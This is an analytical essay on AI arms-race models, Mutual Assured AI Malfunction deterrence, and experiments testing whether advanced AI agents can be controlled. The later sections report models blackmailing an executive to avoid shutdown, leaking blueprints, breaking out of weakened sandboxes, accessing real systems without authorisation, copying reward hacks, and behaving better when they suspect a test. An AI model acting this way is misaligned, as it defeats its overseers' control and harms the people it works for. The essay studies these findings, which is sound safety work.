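Teams take more care when there is less enmity (e) between them. At e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level (s) of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose complete safety only when e falls to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals build trust, share discoveries and merge their projects.

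They were surprised to find that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

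A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. When every team knows all the capabilities, how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead, and it cuts precautions heavily when a rival is close. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that already know their own capability are sometimes safer if they also learn each other's, as in the lower half of the table, but if μ is large enough this raises the risk. The result gives rivals a reason to be wary of comparing progress. It has little bearing on whether they should inspect each other's precautions, because no team in the model can see how careful the others are or make a deal that depends on it.

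The model also assumes that every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount. Jackson (2026), writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, disputes this for competition between countries. Jackson describes part of the contest as a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so good risk management is an advantage. This is plausible for failures that a country survives and learns from, but less so if there is a single finishing line and the first serious mistake is final, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

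The value of e probably matters most. If a government thinks losing the race would be only a tenth as bad as a disaster, then e = 0.1. In the version where competitors don't know anyone's capability, even their own, and μ = 1, even ten competitors would then choose complete safety. Two competitors start cutting corners only if losing is more than half as bad as a disaster. Anyone who wants a country to race despite the danger therefore has to show that losing would be terrible.

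### From an essay to the White House

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to show this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the coalition's. The leader might even be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule for ever, because his robot police would not rebel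 against him.

He thought China could catch up by building faster and stealing what it lacked. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought American laboratories guarded their methods so poorly that Chinese spies could easily steal them.

Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control seriously, and he presents the race as a way to reduce it. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check its systems. He calls a safety treaty between equals "fanciful". He argues that America should pull clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

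Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a lead that may not exist. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) cites an estimate by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that American and Chinese AI are only months apart. By Aschenbrenner's own reckoning, a lead that small leaves no margin for safety. He would answer that the laboratories must tighten their security first, but until they do, racing brings the danger he describes without the lead meant to offset it.

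In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, adopted the idea of a race. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report. They proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which puts a defence project at the front of the queue for supplies. These measures would speed up the work but would not help keep the resulting AI under control.

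In February 2025, Axios (2025) discussed this call alongside the government's plans for regulation. Both parties were eager to outcompete China, and the Trump administration and Congress preferred to regulate the AI industry lightly. Together these policies would push companies to build the most powerful systems possible while requiring little of them.

Five months later the White House released its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Donald Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan has three parts: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025).

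Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without a crash programme to build superintelligence. The Action Plan is closer to seeking a general American lead. But a Chinese official who reads about "unchallenged" dominance has little reason to assume that America would stop short of the most powerful system it could build.

### Deterrence by sabotage

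Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, wanted neither a race for a monopoly nor a voluntary pause. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence might let one state dominate the rest, but think a Manhattan-style project to build it would be self-defeating. They argue that satellites would easily spot the project's compound, that a large share of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait passively for the result.

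Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated recursive self-improvement, which they call an *intelligence recursion*. In their example, a single AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think that anyone who started an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, because nobody can safely rehearse its later stages. They also fear that governments would start one anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent.

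An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everybody, and a controlled one would let its owner dominate everybody else. Any state that saw a rival preparing a recursion would have good reason to sabotage it. If both powers understand this, neither should attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the leading AI powers' situation. In the race model's terms, the threat removes the reward for cutting corners, because a team that pulled ahead would have its project sabotaged.

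They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, starting with the mildest.

1. Spies read a laboratory's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers steal a model's weights, secretly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

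Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could hardly protect itself by burying its computers. Building an underground data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project. They want states to agree not to try, since even a rumour of such a site could provoke an attack. They also recommend that states tell each other what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

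Threats of this kind might restrain governments but not terrorists, who could use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, so the second part of the strategy is *nonproliferation*. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, officials would check that the chips stay where they should be, and the chips could switch off if they detected that they had crossed a border. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests.

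The third part, *competitiveness*, covers most of what governments already wanted from AI. America would make more chips at home, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off its supply. It would also adopt AI weapons, pass laws for AI agents and prepare for job losses. Under MAIM, countries would therefore keep competing to build and use AI, and would threaten only projects that could give one of them a monopoly.

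### Could the threat keep the peace?

This requires each side to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. America might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real bid that relied on a better algorithm instead of more chips. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American competitors.

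False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for superintelligence, and intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of those but also raise the alarm over 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, nearly three attacks in four would hit a harmless project. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

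Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and clear signals would reduce the danger. They are probably right that the problem comes from poor visibility. But under MAIM, both sides also prepare their attacks in advance and make it known that they are willing to carry them out, and a state that has done so can act on a false alarm much more quickly.

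Another objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a line at fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks this is far too late, and that a country could approach the line in steps each too small to justify an attack. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety organisation in California.) He adds that developers can't separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, because a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research. He also considers the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

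Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. However, a vague threshold leaves much more room for honest mistakes when a company hands its research over to AI, because that happens gradually and in private, while everyone notices a blackout on the day it happens.

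Abecassis would set the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which other states can watch more easily. People would then have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. This makes his version of deterrence much closer to a pause.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that an AI developer can restore a copy of its model saved before an attack. In the simulated crises he had seen, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped them. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses about as much by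 giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Some arithmetic supports them. If a government thinks superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, the attempt is worth making unless sabotage reduces the chance of success below 1 per cent. Abecassis concedes that a cautious government might give up sooner. To deter a bold one, the other side would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which means escalating towards war.

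Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* made a stronger claim, presenting MAIM as a stable counterpart to nuclear deterrence. A few years' delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate.

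### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing, but they accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They say a country that wins under these conditions has to survive three dangers that the same assumptions make worse.

The first risk is **war**, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack while it still can. It might bet that a limited strike on data centres would not start a nuclear war. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a rival whose spies get into the project can keep pace by stealing the results, and a rival that is shut out has more reason to use force. A race could also turn a dispute over something else into a war, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026),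 it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in one.

Loss of control becomes both more likely and more harmful. An AI that can defeat every army on earth also threatens the country that built it. To leave all rivals behind, it would have to improve too quickly for them to respond, which would give its builders very little time to develop new methods of control.

Amadori and colleagues also raise the danger of a coup, which remains possible even if the builders stay in control. A race that Americans justify as a defence of democracy could therefore end it in America.

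If these dangers are as large as Katzke and Futerman think, the situation is what they call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability a country assigns to the other holding back. Restraint then brings 10p on average and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

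This result depends heavily on the score of 2 for a country that races alone. If that score were 9, a country would need to be 50 per cent sure its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were above 10, no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about this number. He thinks a country that reached superintelligence alone would be safe and dominant, while they think it would probably face a war, an AI it couldn't control or a coup.

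Many people in security policy think a rival would cheat on any limit. The USCC accuses China of "blatant disregard for global norms and international agreements". Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the race for a monopoly, but they make a similar objection to a moratorium. They argue that armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking and acting without supervision, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

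Aschenbrenner argues that a country might gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than it could have by cheating on the nuclear arms control deals of the 1980s. Those deals left America and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If both had got rid of all their warheads, a side that secretly had a few could have threatened everyone. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be like total disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

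Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections close enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites can see and that inspectors could distinguish from civilian ones. How inspectors would tell them apart is largely a technical question, but there is already reason to doubt that they could. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already funding superintelligence projects. Much of that work takes place in companies that also sell AI to the public, so a single project may be both civilian and dangerous.

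*The Manhattan Trap* gives another example, which shows how little suspicion it might take to restart the race. America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. America therefore goes ahead, and would do so at any suspicion above 10 per cent. To hold back, it would need to be at least 90 per cent sure that China would too, compared with 11 per cent in the earlier example. The threshold is higher because this example counts only the danger of losing control, and leaves out war and a coup. If America put the combined risk of all three at 50 per cent, it could tolerate a 50 per cent chance of Chinese cheating.

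In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a model that allows for both views. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, two governments each choose to pause or to race. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which can be much worse than losing to the rival. If both governments fear catastrophe enough, they pause without having to trust each other. If they fear it somewhat less, they pause only if each expects the other to. If they fear it too little, both race, and this is most likely when they are evenly matched.

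In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the country behind takes the chance to carry on, as the security officials expect. The model therefore shows that the officials are right under some conditions and wrong under others, depending largely on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are still narrow but improving. However, much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are a better guide to what researchers and voters fear than to what a president would risk.

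A pause also becomes easier in their model if the winner gains less. Several RAND analysts propose similar routes to stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt, so that an attack on it would achieve less. It draws on the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

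Hendrycks and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history and want the largest data centres to stay vulnerable to sabotage. If a lead in AI is valuable but not overwhelming, resilient data centres seem the better choice because they give both sides less reason to strike first. But if superintelligence would let its first owner overpower everyone else, a data centre that nobody could sabotage would alarm a rival more than anything else America or China could build.

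## Since 2025: what tests show about whether advanced AI can be controlled

The arguments about racing depend heavily on the chance that the builders of a very powerful AI would lose control of it, which nobody has measured. Katzke and Futerman used an invented figure of 10 per cent in one of their examples. Until recently, scientists argued about this chance mostly from general principles. Since 2025 they have also had experiments in which researchers give AI agents opportunities to misbehave and count how often the agents do so. None of these agents is superintelligent, so the results cannot establish what a superintelligence would do, but they bear on the reasons scientists give for hope or despair.

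### Why scientists expect different things

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow an AI instead of designing it, and that nobody can read its goals from its weights. People can correct a weak system's mistakes, but once a system is strong enough to resist correction, the method for controlling it has to work the first time, on a system more capable than any they have practised on.

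The book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, compares the field to alchemy in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* and treats the disagreement among experts as a symptom of immaturity. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the research behind modern AI, but Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that immaturity usually makes a field safe, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. AI companies, however, can build stronger systems every year without settling the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the field's immaturity doesn't prove their thesis. It also counts somewhat against their own confidence, because people in an immature field are badly placed to know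 what will turn out to be impossible.

Hinton and Bengio think control is unsolved but not hopeless, and want developers to proceed only with safeguards. Hinton's own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50 per cent, according to the same website. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes his reason, that things more intelligent than people "are going to manipulate you". If he is right, an off switch could fail because the AI manipulates the person guarding it. Bengio relies more on observation. In December 2025 he pointed to "deceptive and self-preserving behaviors" in advanced models, which he thought might mean that AI was developing strategies that conflict with human oversight.

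Many researchers at the laboratories expect to improve control one fault at a time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs in understanding how AI models work internally had convinced him that the field was on the right track, though it would have to hurry to keep up with the models' growing abilities. His company, Anthropic, takes a similar approach to failures. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models that engineers can try to train away: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

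Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) turns this approach into a chain of claims. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known faults will do little harm, and that a severe, pervasive, unnoticed fault is very unlikely. If such a fault did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is the whole problem, because repairing faults one at a time works only as long as the next model resembles the last one.

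LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that real intelligence requires. He also thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to build later systems around fixed objectives and guardrails. His low opinion of language models now looks mistaken. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. LeCun's argument about the desire to dominate does not depend on his view of language models and needs a separate test.

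In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect people to control AI roughly as they control other powerful technologies. They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. A company can restrict an agent's access, keep logs, require approval for risky steps and install a fail-safe, and none of these measures requires the agent to have good aims. They also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly enough for these measures to develop. Because their view does not predict that models will behave well, evidence of bad behaviour alone cannot refute it, but evidence that the restrictions fail would count against it.

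### Claude Opus 4 and the threat of replacement

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a test in which the model read a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described a more capable replacement with the same values. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of this result on his weblog.

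Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published the following month, extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a company's email and could send messages without approval. Alex learned that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In some versions the researchers also gave Alex a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each version 100 times per model. The results for seven of the models show how much the goal mattered.

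| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In a related test without any threat of replacement, all 16 models at least sometimes leaked confidential blueprints to a company that claimed to share their goal, and several nearly always did.

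A pessimist concludes that safety training makes models behave well on the surface without giving them good aims. These models would normally refuse a request for help with blackmail, yet they chose it themselves when it served a purpose, often after noting that it was unethical. An optimist answers that the researchers steered the models towards blackmail. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They implied that honest appeals to Kyle had already failed, made the rest of the board unreachable, and left blackmail as the only apparent way out. An agent in a real office would rarely face such a clear-cut choice, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

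The optimist is right that a rate of 96 per cent, in a situation chosen for its high rate, does not indicate how often an agent will blackmail its employer. But the pessimist needs only the weaker claim that the training of 2025 had not given these models a firm rule against blackmail, and the experiment is good evidence for that. The control runs show that the models resorted to blackmail because of the threat and the goal, not simply because they had read someone's secrets.

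The experiment gives less support to the idea that models want to survive. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone when only its own survival was at stake, but it did in four runs out of five when it also had a goal to protect. This fits LeCun's belief that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate, but it undermines the comfort he takes from that belief, because an agent with no such will can still do harm in pursuit of a goal that someone gave it.

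Later models seem to do better. Circlo, a website that reported on Anthropic's follow-up work, writes that Claude Haiku 4.5 and later models no longer blackmail in these tests, after the company trained them on ethical guidelines and the reasons behind them. The laboratory researchers would predict this. But the scenario had been famous for months, and a developer can train a model to avoid a particular misdeed without changing the disposition behind it, so the same result on a new scenario would be more impressive.

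### Agents in a leaky sandbox

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on ordinary restrictions like this, but sandboxes often have holes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when they find a hole.

Anthropic built 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Yang's (2026) report for the Chinese news site DoNews. Each scenario gives a model a routine maintenance task that something outside the sandbox, such as a file or password, would help it finish. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first so that the test cannot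 affect real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

Anthropic counts separately how often a model reaches outside, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often that use lacks any reasonable claim to permission. The headline figures from the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 are for use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Yang gives Anthropic's figures for unjustified use, a narrower measure, as 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But these newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

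The twelvefold fall between two versions of the same model supports those who believe in gradual improvement, but sceptics can point out that the new model still probes the limits on its access about one time in four, and that Anthropic is not sure why it behaves better once it gets past them. The company suspects that including access limits in the training data and exercises helped, but it has not ruled out other causes, so the improvement may not carry over to the next model.

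The design of this test supports the optimist's case more than that of the blackmail test did. All the models faced the same kinds of temptation, so the comparison between them is fairly sound, and there are enough scenarios that luck cannot explain a gap between 39 and 3 per cent. The test does not measure how often an agent will break out of a company's sandbox in ordinary use. That depends on how many sandboxes have flaws and how many of those flaws give access to something useful, and Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world probabilities.

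Siren also tested simple precautions. A few lines of instructions cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. They told the model what kind of sandbox it was in, what was off limits, and to stop and report if it lacked permission. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes and an automatic check on commands before they ran. With all three measures in place, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because several ordinary measures together made even the worst-behaved model fairly safe in this setting.

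A result of zero failures still has a margin of error. A model that fails once in 600 scenarios on average has roughly a 6 per cent chance of getting through 1,700 independent scenarios without failing. A clean result therefore makes failure rates much above one in 600 unlikely, but does little to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

### Small rates and heavy use

Rates of that size matter because agents do so much work. If an agent gives in to 3.1 per cent of temptations like those in Siren, it has a 96.9 per cent chance of resisting each one, but only about a 50 per cent chance of resisting 22 in a row (0.969²² ≈ 0.5).

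The rates are far lower in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and that the model took them to finish a user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. A hundred million outputs could still include nearly 10,000 such actions.

Such a rate can look much bigger or smaller depending on which records are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into somebody's real system, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million records, which found four cases, or one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because most of the added records came from work in which a model had no chance to break into anything,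 not because the models had become safer.

A more useful calculation multiplies the number of real opportunities to cause harm by the chance that the agent takes one, the chance that nobody stops it, and the harm that follows. If the harm is a deleted inbox or a wiped database, a business can tolerate the expected loss, insure against it and reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe risks of this kind. In what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control, the harm is total and irreversible, so even a tiny chance per opportunity is too high if there are many opportunities. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with that case. The two pairs could agree on every failure rate that Anthropic has published and still disagree about whether to continue developing advanced AI, because they disagree about whether an AI system could ever do that much harm.

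The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, as they roughly are when different drivers crash different cars. But copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, and they increasingly read each other's output.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid, who works at Harvard Business School, registered the plan for each experiment in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

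Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing the expected answer into the program, and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish honestly. An agent that passed every test had therefore almost certainly cheated, which makes misconduct much easier to identify here than in a fictional office scenario.

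Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted. The agents apparently took this description of the grading as permission to cheat. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 did when Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

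Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, so part of the gap may reflect problems that tempted everyone more than others. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent in the older GPT-4.1.

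Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record both shows agents how to cheat and makes cheating seem permitted, because every honest solution fails the faulty test and the recorded cheat passes it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels on cheats, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest.

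Early warnings reduced cheating sharply. When agents could see one other agent cheating and nobody had warned against it, 61 of 80 cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents ignored the warning.

Developers may have been testing the wrong thing, since most published safety tests examine one agent at a time. A model that almost always behaves when it works alone may almost never behave alongside a teammate that has got away with cheating. The remedies, though, may be routine and inexpensive. A company can mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and make sure that warnings arrive before approval. Even without these measures, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

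Vaid's design is the strongest of the three for showing cause and effect, because planting the records let Vaid change one thing at a time. The study firmly supports the claim that seeing an accepted cheat makes many models cheat. It gives little evidence about how often a first cheat appears in real companies, since Vaid planted most of the first cheats, or about tasks other than programming with a broken test. In addition, about 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single model.

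Claude Opus 5.5's clean record gives the optimist only limited support, because Vaid tested just one Anthropic model and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cheating also faded in some conditions. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

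### When a model suspects a test

All these results apply to real use only if models behave the same way there as in tests. To check this, researchers in Anthropic's 2025 study asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8 per cent of the time and in real use 21.4 per cent of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5 per cent of those it judged to be tests.

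Tests may well make models look better than they are, but this study can't establish that, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs. The model itself judged which runs were real, and whatever led it to call one run real may also have led it to take the threat more seriously. What a model writes about its beliefs may also differ from what drives its behaviour, a limitation reported in the study. A proper experiment would change only the model's belief about whether the run was real.

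Researchers have come close to this by intervening inside a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case. During safety tests, the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic's researchers weakened internal patterns associated with that suspicion. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that part, though by no means all, of the model's good behaviour had depended on the suspicion.

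Models have since become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In safety audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures. In a British government test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models seem to suspect a test much less often with real users. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports internal signs of this suspicion in a Claude model on 26 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

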